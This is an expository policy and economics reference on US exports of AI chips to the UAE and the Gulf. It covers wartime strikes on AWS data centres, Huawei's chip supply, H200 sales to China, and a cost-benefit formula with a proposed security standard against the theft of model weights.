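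Chips installed in early 2027 will be about two years old when the next president takes office in January 2029. A building that opens at the same time and lasts 20 years will be in use through five presidential elections. Policy could also loosen. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment as the UAE, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring one country over the others.

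Allies face this risk too. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a NATO member since 1952, from the F-35 programme because it had bought the S-400.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, in the UAE. Another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reports that AWS told customers in the region to move their work elsewhere immediately. The outages interrupted some banking services.

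Cloud companies protect customers from accidents by dividing a region into availability zones, each with one or more data centres of its own. A fire or power failure in one zone should leave the others running. This works when failures are independent, but an enemy can hit several zones in the same campaign. In April a second zone in Amazon's Bahrain region failed, and the whole region went offline. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles struck Amazon's sites there again.

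In September AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers in Bahrain had moved before April, and many others recovered from backups. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers who had kept their data only in the lost zones will not get it back. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE but has given no date for full service, and for Bahrain it has promised only a further update in early 2027.

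CSIS had warned of such attacks before the war, citing the 2019 drone strikes on Saudi Aramco, which disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. Aramco restored its output within weeks, but parts of Amazon's network were still down after six months.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site because it had "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". They also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. So an American operator helps with functional control but can also make a site a more attractive target.

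After an attack, a company like Amazon can move its customers to another continent, but Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that a state with its own data centre may have nowhere to move public services or banking. The sovereign computing power that Gulf governments want most is therefore the hardest to replace. A developer training a model would lose less if it had saved recent copies elsewhere, but it would still need thousands of other chips to continue training.

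Some sites in allied countries are exposed too. South Korea's data centres are within range of North Korean missiles, and Narvik, in Norway, is only a few hundred kilometres from Russia. A defence treaty helps to deter an attack on either country. AI campuses in the Gulf did not deter Iran, although some analysts had hoped they would by giving the United States more to defend. The campuses may still draw the United States further into the region's defence, a burden that chip prices don't reflect.

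### How war changes the returns

Two of the Just Security article's authors modelled the economics of data centres. In their model, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the war, compared with about 24 in the United States. They then assumed that war would add six months to construction, 10 per cent to building costs excluding computers, and an annual insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital cost. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

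The six-month delay alone turns a two-month lead into a four-month lag. If the building costs $1 billion and the computers $3 billion, the extra building costs would be $100 million and the insurance $20 million a year. If the site would earn $1 billion a year, the delay postpones $500 million of revenue, so the delay is likely to matter most.

The insurance premium of 0.5 per cent looks low, because it covers the expected losses only if a site is destroyed about once in 200 years. Within seven months, Amazon had lost the use of its whole Bahrain region and a third of its zones in the UAE. A lasting peace could make 0.5 per cent reasonable again, but an insurer who expected more fighting would charge much more. The estimate also leaves out the risk of losing staff. A survey that Just Security cites found that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, and people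 who came for a job can leave if the country is attacked.

Developers are still building data centres in the Middle East. The region has about 1 gigawatt of capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned, according to figures in EnterpriseAM. Satellite images show continued work on Stargate UAE, and Emirati officials have raised the possibility of putting data centres underground. Soliman points out that Ukraine has also kept building under fire. Customers are more cautious. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

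## What would have happened without the deal?

Without American chips, the Gulf states would probably have had much less computing power within their borders until at least 2027. Huawei had too few chips to replace Nvidia's, and the other alternatives would mostly have put the computers in another country. What American companies would have done with those chips is less clear. In 2025, at least one of the largest companies had more chips than it could power, but by late 2026 Nvidia had such a long backlog of orders that it expected to lose no revenue from new export limits.

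### How many chips China could supply

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Its main model at the time, the 910C, has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so the whole year's output would equal about 160,000 H100s. The 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the UAE reportedly negotiated equal 1.25 million H100s, nearly eight times as much. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would still have well under half the computing power of the UAE's yearly supply.

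Huawei had also lost TSMC as a supplier. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC had made most of the silicon for Ascend chips without knowing it was for Huawei, because a company called Sophgo placed the orders. TSMC has since stopped supplying Sophgo, which leaves Huawei dependent on less advanced Chinese factories.

The clearest evidence so far came in September 2026, when Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said "we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China" and that Huawei therefore had no plan for a full expansion abroad (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei does supply limited volumes to some countries where demand is especially strong (Boursorama, *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*). Xu did not name the countries.

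Chinese prices support the view that China has few good chips to spare for customers abroad. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is over $110,000 a chip.

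### How good the chips are

Most of Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. The table below uses figures from a Tom's Hardware comparison, which seems to list the H200 and B300 at their advertised speeds. Those are twice the dense speeds, so the table halves them to make them comparable with the rest. An H100 performs about 1.98 quadrillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Release | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
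|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Late 2023 | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | Late 2025 | 2.5 | 279 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia R200 | Late 2026 | 8.8 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 1.0 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 3.6 (preliminary) | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s (preliminary) |

By this measure, the 960DT reaches the H200's speed more than three years after Nvidia released the H200. To match the 35,000 GB300s that BIS authorised for G42, Huawei would have to supply about 175,000 of the 950DT.

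The gap is smaller in memory, which matters more for some uses. When a chip runs a trained model to answer users' questions, it often spends much of its time fetching the model's weights, so its speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Huawei's 960DT should have slightly more bandwidth than Nvidia's B300. A Gulf ministry could therefore manage with Huawei's chips if it wanted to run an existing model for its staff. They would be a poor substitute if a company wanted to train a frontier model.

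Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them, in clusters of up to 15,488. Tom's Hardware expects the clusters' electricity use to make them uncompetitive wherever customers can buy from Nvidia or AMD. Electricity is a smaller obstacle in the Gulf, which has plenty of cheap energy. The main obstacle for a Gulf buyer is Huawei's shortage of chips, since large clusters need so many of them.

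### Huawei's offers abroad and the American warning

Huawei has been looking for foreign customers despite its shortage. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) names Malaysia and Egypt as markets it is exploring, and Patrick (2026) reports in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* that it might also install Ascend chips in Latin America.

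Malaysia has the most concrete project. In September 2026 it was evaluating Huawei's 910C for a state-backed AI system costing 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), which is meant to keep national data under Malaysian control. Wang (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear and the government had not announced a supplier. At $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the entire budget would buy about 16,000, less than a fifth of G42's authorisation. Huawei might well be able to supply a project of that size.

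Malaysia was considering buying Huawei AI chips despite an American warning about them, according to Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. In May 2025, the week of the Gulf deals, the Commerce Department issued guidance that, according to Patel and colleagues, treated the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a breach of export controls, because Huawei probably needed American technology to make them and had no licence for it. Schneider, in ChinaTalk, thought this gave Washington a powerful way to keep undecided countries from buying Chinese chips.

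BIS's warning against using Huawei's chips should work best on a company such as G42, which wants Nvidia's chips and would lose them if BIS punished it. A buyer that Washington has already refused has much less to lose. American threats against Huawei's customers are therefore more effective when Washington also offers those customers American chips.

A government can also easily let it be known that it is considering Huawei just to get better terms from Washington, without intending to buy, so an evaluation is weaker evidence than an order.

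### Renting, building abroad and waiting

A Gulf buyer had other ways to get computing power, the simplest being to rent it. The November 2026 limits on large rentals apply to companies from China and other embargoed states, so an Emirati or Saudi company can still rent as much as it likes from an American cloud company in Finland.

It could also own chips in a third country. According to Patel and colleagues, G42's cloud business already ran chips in the United States and Africa in 2025 and planned sites in France and Italy, while its data-centre company was looking at a 100-megawatt site in Turkey. The 2023 licence requirement depended on where the chips went, except for companies from embargoed states. An Emirati company could therefore apparently buy chips for a site in France without the licence it needed for one in Abu Dhabi.

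MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI fund, is also investing in a campus near Paris, alongside Nvidia and the French developer Mistral. The project is worth €8.5 billion, and its first phase is due in 2028. The planned 1.4 gigawatts would be enough for about 700,000 GB200s, more than the 500,000 chips G42 would receive in five years at its reported share of the Emirati deal. France would govern the site, and MGX is only one of the investors, but on quantity alone the campus was a much better alternative to the deal than Huawei.

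Just Security suggests that investing abroad may still look more attractive than building at home, because G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies. Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund has also invested heavily in data infrastructure abroad while AI ventures in Kuwait have struggled.

Finally, a buyer could wait. Waiting puts a company that wants to train frontier models behind its competitors. A government that mainly wants to use models loses much less by waiting, since the same money will later buy better models and chips. The UAE's AI minister has described his country's plans as a measured expansion that does not run ahead of demand, and Saudi officials were emphasising applications over training even before the war. Waiting also worked politically, as G42 could buy unlimited chips without a licence less than three years after the licence requirement of 2023.

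| Alternative | Computing power available by 2027 | What the buyer would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips at home | Probably tens of thousands of H100-equivalents at most | Frontier performance, Nvidia's software and possibly American goodwill |
| Renting abroad | Large, if providers have spare capacity | A domestic industry and secure access |
| Owning chips abroad | Large, though some projects open only in 2028 | Legal control over the site |
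| Waiting | None at first | Time, mainly for a company that trains its own models |

The first figure is a rough estimate from Huawei's production and Xu's statement.

### Chinese chips or no chips?

Trump administration officials expected the UAE to try Chinese alternatives if Washington kept limiting its access, according to a New York Times report quoted in ChinaTalk. Schneider replied that the Gulf's best alternative "wasn't Huawei chips, it was no chips". A week before the deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) had taken much the same view in *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, arguing that China couldn't yet meet its own demand, let alone export at scale.

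Schneider was right about a campus of hundreds of thousands of chips. Xu confirmed it 16 months later, and he had no obvious reason to understate what Huawei could sell. China very probably could not have supplied the chips for Stargate UAE in 2025 or 2026.

His claim is overstated for a smaller project. Huawei sells some chips abroad, its cloud company already operates in Saudi Arabia, and the Chinese government might give a strategic customer priority over a company at home. Beijing showed in 2026 that it will accept a shortage for political reasons, when it held back imports of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies badly wanted.

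Refusing to export the chips would have kept the UAE from hosting a frontier data centre, but Emiratis could still have invested in AI and rented computers abroad. A refusal would therefore have done a lot for an exporter that feared a new AI power in the region, but little for one that only wanted to limit what Emirati companies could do with AI.

The answer will soon change. Huawei expects to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, just before G42's approval expires, and plans a new generation every year after that. If its manufacturing catches up with its chip designs, the Gulf will have a real second supplier by the end of the decade.

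### Bargaining power before signature

A buyer's alternatives determine how much the exporter can demand. Let *V* be what the American chips are worth to the buyer, over and above their price, and *A* what its best alternative is worth. The buyer will accept a deal only if the concessions cost it less than

*V* − *A*.

Suppose the chips are worth $10 billion to the UAE and its best alternative is worth $2 billion. Washington can then ask for concessions worth up to $8 billion. If the alternative is worth $7 billion, Washington can ask for only $3 billion.

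The same subtraction shows how much a refusal would hurt the buyer. A refusal costs the UAE $8 billion if its alternative is worth $2 billion, but only $3 billion if the alternative is worth $7 billion. The better the buyer's alternative, the less effective a refusal is and the less the exporter can demand in exchange for the deal.

This creates a problem for anyone who defends the Gulf deals by warning about China. If the UAE really could have turned to Huawei, the United States could not have demanded much in return, and claims of great concessions need explaining. If it could not, the United States could have asked for more than it seems to have got. Schneider's view also implies that a buyer with no alternative, which an exporter can most effectively refuse, is the buyer that will concede the most.

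The realistic alternative may therefore be a tougher deal rather than no deal. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed one. American companies would build some data centres with local partners but keep their largest operations at home. Emirati companies would get enough chips to train models one generation behind the best, and the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors. The actual deals look worse compared with this proposal than compared with no deal.

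A strong bargaining position helps the exporter only if it is willing to walk away and the buyer believes that it is. President Trump went to the Gulf to announce deals, and two days before the Emirati announcement his administration told officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. The older licence requirement remained, so the United States could still have refused, but the Emirati government had little reason to expect that it would.

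The exporter has alternatives too. The more the United States needed Gulf electricity or money, the less it could demand. This is one reason it matters what was holding American companies back.

### What limited American companies

Electricity was the main limit for some of the largest companies in 2025. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November that the company's problem was a lack of finished buildings with a power supply, not a shortage of chips. It had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in, though he did not say how many.

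In Santa Clara, California, two new data centres of 48 megawatts each stood empty in late 2025 because the city's electricity company could not yet supply them. It expected to finish upgrading its network in 2028. Together they could have held about 48,000 GB200s, more than BIS authorised for G42 around the same time. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, the local utility warned in 2024 that its largest new customers might have to wait up to seven years for a connection.

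These delays are partly due to permits. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that companies would find ways to build in America if state and federal regulators made decisions faster. Some companies have avoided the grid altogether. Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines on its own site in Memphis, which shows that a company can often get power sooner if it is willing to pay more and put up with objections from neighbours.

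Chips were scarce at the same time. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in May 2025 that every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find, so a sale to the Gulf would take chips from American businesses. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads in high-bandwidth memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive said he had asked cloud companies whether electricity would delay them, and they had told him TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

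The newest evidence supports the same conclusion. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November 2026 rule on Chinese rentals could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. But The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many customers were waiting for the company's newest chips. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but if she was right, Nvidia will sell any new chips that one customer can't have to another.

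Nadella and the chip buyers could all be telling the truth. A company that bought chips early might be waiting for buildings to put them in, while a smaller competitor with an empty building waits for chips. The first company could sell some of its chips to the second, but companies rarely sell scarce chips to a rival.

**Capital** seems to have been the least binding limit, at least for the largest companies. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors in October 2025 that they would together spend about $290 billion that year, mostly on data centres and equipment. The same month, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and received orders for about four times as much. Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that the big cloud companies had the cash but lacked "the stomach for speculative investments". They thought cautious finance chiefs were holding back spending even though existing chips were in very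 heavy use, and that Gulf investors would take more risk.

Gulf money can still help if the problem is caution or if the borrower is a small company with poor credit. But when the factories are already full, extra money doesn't produce more chips in the short run and instead affects who gets them and what they pay.

### Building at home, in the Gulf or in an allied country

Before the war, a site in the UAE took on average only about two months less to connect than an American one, according to Just Security. The war has probably erased that lead.

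Such averages can mislead because they leave out projects that never get a connection. If two American sites took 24 months each and a utility turned away a third, the average would still be 24 months. So even if the average American project was nearly as quick as one in the Gulf, the Gulf could still have offered electricity for chips that could not get it in America.

But the Gulf was not the only place with spare energy. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy named Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable allies with plenty of it. No comparable average exists for these countries, but the plans for the best-known Norwegian site were at least as fast as the Emirati ones:

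| Project | Size | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, before the war | 100 MW | About 22 months | Modelled average |
| United States | 100 MW | About 24 months | Modelled average |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 200 MW | Up to 19 months | Plan, from announcement to the end of 2026 |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | 17 months | Plan, from announcement to the end of 2026 |

The first gigawatt or so of the Emirati campus could probably have gone to several allied countries in about the same time, so American electricity shortages are a good argument for building abroad but a much weaker one for building in the Gulf. Plans often slip, though, and not every ally is suitable. OpenAI reportedly suspended its British project partly because of energy costs. Northern Norway also can't host 5 gigawatts as easily as a desert with its own gas fields.

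Companies may also go to the Gulf even if they don't need to. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy feared that once one American developer used cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors would feel they had to follow. In that case, the campus would house chips that could have run in the United States at a higher cost.

### From the limit to the displacement

Displacement is the share of exported chips that American companies would otherwise have run at home. It depends on which limit binds. Suppose that in a given year the companies could obtain *S* chips, supply electricity to *P* and pay for *K*. They run whichever number is smallest. If the United States exports *E* of the chips, the displacement is

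[min(*S*, *P*, *K*) − min(*S* − *E*, *P*, *K*)] ÷ *E*.

Take an invented example in which 5 million chips are available, money is no obstacle, and 500,000 chips go abroad:

| American companies have power for | Chips run at home without the export | Chips run at home with it | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4 million | 4 million | 0% |
| 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 4.5 million | 60% |
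| 6 million | 5 million | 4.5 million | 100% |

In the top row, a million chips have no power supply at home, so America can export half a million without reducing the number it runs. In the bottom row, every exported chip means one fewer running in America. A fairly modest increase in generating capacity is enough to move the country from the first case to the second. The amount exported also matters. With power for 4.8 million chips, the first 200,000 exports displace nothing, and each one after that displaces a chip at home.

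The limit can therefore change while an exported chip is still fairly new. Suppose a chip with a five-year life would have waited nine months in a warehouse for a new substation and then run for the remaining 51. Exporting it gains nine months of use, but the United States loses the other 51, or 85 per cent of the chip's life. So a temporary power shortage justifies exporting chips only if it lasts for much of their working lives.

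This overstates the loss if electricity stays scarce. Once the substation opens, the data center's owner would rather install newer chips that do more work for the same power, and the old ones might stay in the warehouse. Exporting older chips is therefore less likely to displace other uses than exporting the latest generation.

Displacement is smaller than the backlog suggests for two further reasons. First, some of the customers waiting for Nvidia's chips are European or Asian, so a chip withheld from Abu Dhabi might go to Paris or Tokyo rather than Texas. Second, large Gulf orders can help persuade TSMC and the memory makers to build more factories, which would increase supply, though only after several years.

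On this evidence, displacement was probably moderate for chips exported in 2025, when several large companies were waiting for power, and higher for the newest chips by the end of 2026. Nobody has published a reliable estimate, and the companies rarely disclose how many chips they have in storage.

### Selling H200s directly to China

The case for refusing chips to the Gulf rests partly on keeping them from China, but in January 2026 the United States began to allow chip sales to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) quoted Kessler as saying that selling the H200 (an H100 with more memory) under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

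The rule covers only chips that ship from the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must first test a sample of each shipment. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on chips that enter the country but are not meant for use there, according to Mondaq. The tariff on a billion dollars' worth of chips would be $250 million. Chips for Abu Dhabi normally go straight from Taiwan, so they avoid the tariff.

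The seller's certificate that an export will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them is the closest thing in American law to a displacement test, but it has gaps. BIS allows for "normal lead times", so if American customers ordinarily wait a year, a year's wait may not count as a delay. The certificate covers only orders for chips to be used inside the United States, so it would not protect an American company's order for a data centre in Norway. The factory condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes and could switch production between them.

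Shipments of each product to China are capped at half the amount American customers have received, so the cap for the H200 will more or less stop growing as those customers move to newer chips.

Kress's description of the backlog suggests that Nvidia would struggle to provide the same certificate if it needed one to sell its newest chips to G42. Providing one for older chips would be easier.

### What reached China

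In practice, the Chinese government limited the sales more than the American government did. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

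AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia AI chips. If each had an allowance of 100,000, the total would be a million chips. People who spoke to Reuters said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, while some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

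That last figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October, or only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted the rest as sold yet, or the estimate may be too high.

Kress then announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason or saying whether they would resume. Chinese companies have other sources. They ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

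### How sales to China affect a refusal in the Gulf

Refusing to sell chips to the Gulf for fear that they will leak to China is less useful if China can buy chips directly. A million H200s would exceed the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If 1 per cent of G42's first authorised purchase were diverted to China, China would gain fewer than 900 H100-equivalents. A government that was ready to sell China a million H200s can't easily justify turning down an ally's order over a leak of that size.

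The argument still partly holds for newer chips. The Gulf buys Blackwell and later generations, which the US still bars from sale to China, so any diverted to China would give developers there chips they cannot buy legally. A server with Blackwell chips costs more than 20 million yuan on the Chinese black market.

Sales of American chips to China also affect what the Gulf can buy elsewhere. Each H200 that a Chinese company receives does the work of two Huawei 950DTs, which Huawei could then sell abroad. Supplying China could therefore help Huawei compete in Riyadh, which would weaken Washington's position there. Beijing has prevented this so far by keeping most H200s out and making Chinese companies rely on Huawei. Letting in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could free up to 1.2 million 950DTs, but Huawei would first have to make that many. Chinese companies are also so short of computing power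 that they would probably still buy most of them.

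## How do the conditions combine into a decision?

A short calculation can't settle whether a compute deal is worth making, but it can show which facts matter most. For a campus like the one planned in Abu Dhabi, these are how many of the chips American companies will run there and how many they would have run at home anyway. A leak to China matters a great deal if the site is badly guarded, but less if security is good. The calculation can't account for the theft of a frontier model, and that is the best argument for a minimum security standard.

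### Net gain per exported chip

The following calculation is this reference's own illustration, and its inputs are round numbers, not estimates. A chip that one of the exporter's companies runs, at home or abroad, counts as 1, and everything else is in the same unit:

net gain per exported chip = (*u* − *d*) + *b* + *a*(1 − *u*)*m* − *lh* − *qc*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Share of the chips that the exporter's companies run abroad | 0.8 |
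| *d* | Displacement: the share they would otherwise have run at home | 0.3 |
| *b* | Side benefits, such as investment or diplomatic concessions | 0.1 |
| *a* | Share of the buyer's own chips that it would otherwise have got from a rival supplier | 0.1 |
| *m* | Gain from keeping that rival out, per chip | 0.5 |
| *l* | Share of the computing power that leaks to a rival | 0.05 |
| *h* | Harm from each chip's worth of leaked computing power | 2 |
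| *q* | Chance of a rupture or the loss of the site | 0.1 |
| *c* | Cost of that event, per chip | 1 |

With these values, the result is

0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.41.

Exporting 100,000 chips would then help the exporter as much as giving its companies 41,000 extra ones.

If American companies could have run all of these chips at home, *d* is 1 and the result falls to −0.29. The companies give up 100 chips to get 80 back in another country, and the side benefits don't cover the difference and the risks. With all else equal, the deal breaks even at a displacement of 0.71, so it helps the exporter as long as American companies would have run fewer than 71 of every 100 chips at home.

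If *d* goes back to 0.3 but American companies run only a fifth of the chips abroad, the result is −0.16. The exporter loses even though most of the chips would have stood idle in America, because its companies give up 30 chips in every 100 and get only 20. The gain from keeping a rival out rises from 0.01 to 0.04, since the buyer now has more chips of its own, but that is far too little to offset the loss. The deal breaks even if American companies run about 37 per cent of the chips.

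The same formula can be applied separately to each part of an 80/20 split. Each chip that an American company runs in the Gulf brings a gain of 0.60, and each chip that the local company runs brings a loss of 0.35. The package is worth 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.41, so the exporter in effect gives up the local company's share in exchange for the site and its electricity. Mowshowitz's best-deal condition concerns whether the exporter could have given up less.

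### How much the disputed values change the result

Each row changes one thing in the example and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Result | Who might argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| A chip abroad is worth only 0.6 of a chip at home | +0.09 | People who want frontier development on American soil |
| The buyer would have got all its own chips from China (*a* = 1) | +0.50 | People who fear that a refusal helps Huawei |
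| No side benefits (*b* = 0) | +0.31 | People who doubt the investment promises |
| A leaked chip does five times as much harm (*h* = 10) | +0.01 | People who expect AI to decide the balance of power soon |
| A one-in-three chance of rupture or loss (*q* = 0.33) | +0.18 | People who expect more war, or more reversals in Washington |

The argument about Huawei, which takes up much of the public debate, hardly affects this result because it concerns only the fifth of the chips that the buyer runs itself. It matters much more for a sale to a local company. If American companies run only a fifth of the chips, raising *a* from 0.1 to 1 turns the loss of 0.16 into a gain of 0.20. For a frontier campus, though, a low value of *a* is more realistic. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times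 by 2027.

Side benefits are the hardest input to estimate. BIS put Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion when it justified the July 2026 rule. A year earlier, Mowshowitz wrote in ChinaTalk that the existing stock was $38 billion. The two figures can hardly measure the same thing, and BIS may have included pledges or the shareholdings of sovereign wealth funds. Neither figure isolates the investment that the chips caused, which is the only investment that belongs in *b*.

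Estimates of the harm from a leak depend on which chip is leaked as well as on one's view of AI. A value of 2 is easier to defend for Blackwell chips than for H200s, which the United States already licenses for sale to China.

### Inputs that depend on each other

Changing one value at a time is convenient but somewhat misleading, because several of them move together.

How much leaks depends on who runs the site. Mowshowitz started from a guess that 5–50 per cent of G42's chips might leak and scaled it down to 1–10 per cent for the whole campus, on the generous assumption that nothing would leak from the American share. On the same assumption, if 5 per cent leaks from a campus that is four-fifths American, the local company is leaking a quarter of its computing power. If the American share shrinks to a fifth, the total leak rises to 20 per cent, and the result falls from −0.16 to −0.46.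 A larger American share therefore helps both by putting more computing power in American hands and by reducing the leak, if American operators really do keep rivals out.

A small deal can help the exporter while a larger one on the same terms harms it, because displacement can rise with the size of the deal and the side benefits per chip can fall. For example, a single concession from the partner worth 10,000 chips adds the value of 0.1 chips per chip exported in a deal for 100,000 chips, but only 0.02 in a deal for 500,000.

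A break with the host could also put the chips in a rival's hands. In the example, the exporter loses 1 per chip if it loses the site, which is the value of a chip that an American company can no longer use. This slightly overstates the loss from an ordinary break, since the chips will have aged by then. If the host handed the site to a rival, the exporter would also suffer the harm of 2, for a total loss of about 3 per chip. A 10 per cent chance of that would halve the gain, to 0.21.

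### Why model theft calls for a minimum standard

The costs in the formula grow with the number of chips, but the harm from a stolen model does not, because a spy needs only one copy of the weights.

Suppose the theft of a frontier model would harm the exporter as much as losing 10 million chips (an invented figure). A deal for 100,000 chips that gains the exporter 0.41 of a chip's value on each is worth 41,000 chips, so it becomes a bad deal if it raises the chance of theft by more than 0.41 percentage points. For a site with 1,000 chips and the same gain per chip, the limit is 0.0041 points. A small foreign site that hosts a frontier model is therefore a particularly bad deal, although a rule based on chip numbers would restrict it less than a large one.

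One could add the risk of stolen model weights to the formula as another cost, but nobody can measure a probability as small as 0.4 per cent for an attack by a foreign intelligence service, and nobody knows how much harm the theft would do. An official who wants the deal can therefore always choose numbers that justify it. Nobody can undo the theft either, whereas an exporter that discovers a leak of chips can at least stop deliveries. Mowshowitz wrote that a failure to protect model weights "would be catastrophic".

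The exporter can avoid the estimate by setting a minimum standard. It could require, for example, that a developer keep its most capable models off any foreign site until independent testers confirm that the site's defences would usually stop a leading state's cyber agency. The exporter would grant no exemptions in return for promised investment. Until a site passes, it could serve weaker models or models that anyone can already download.

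Spies attack American data centres too, so a standard of no risk at all would close those as well. The standard should therefore apply to the risk that the foreign site adds. This is also a reason not to set such a strict standard for every other risk. Mowshowitz accepts that the optimal amount of chip diversion "is not zero", because preventing the last few losses would cost more than the chips are worth. Diversion should be weighed against the deal's benefits, at least until it becomes large enough to give a rival a frontier cluster.

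Two economic models have features that resemble this division. In Quah's (2025) model of industrial policy, national security concerns have no effect until they reach a tipping point. This fits the idea that a small order for ordinary commercial use needs no special treatment, though the model describes when security begins to change a decision, not what a deal must contain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares ways to release AI models whose weights anyone can download. It counts being unable to recall a copy as a one-time loss, separate from the harm that accumulates each year. It still subtracts that loss from the benefits, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

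### What published models count

Economists and political scientists have modelled export controls on chips, mostly for sales to a rival. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) comes closest to a full cost-benefit model. It models how heavily a government should tax exports of goods with both military and civilian uses.

They follow each good through the supply chain. Of every dollar of American chips sold to China, roughly 20 cents go to the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents come back to American buyers inside imported electronics. A tax on chip exports makes both more expensive. If *w* is the weight the government gives to military competition relative to its own people's consumption, the security part of the best tax is roughly proportional to

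(0.20*w* − 0.10) ÷ (how easily the buyer can replace the chips).

On these numbers, security justifies a higher tax once *w* exceeds one half. The tax should be lower if China can easily make its own chips, because the tax then achieves little. Alekseev and Lin infer from American military spending that the government values winning a conflict with China at about 2.5 times annual US output, though the estimate is sensitive to their assumptions about existing weapons stocks.

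They find that reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy, so a leaky partner weakens the controls on China as well as wasting its own chips. They also find that American export policy becomes much more powerful when the whole Western coalition coordinates, and that industrial policy is five times more effective than trade policy, which supports Mowshowitz's preference for building more power plants at home. But their calibration covers a conflict between the United States and China and treats the rest of the world as a bystander, so it doesn't model a partner that hosts chips for American companies.

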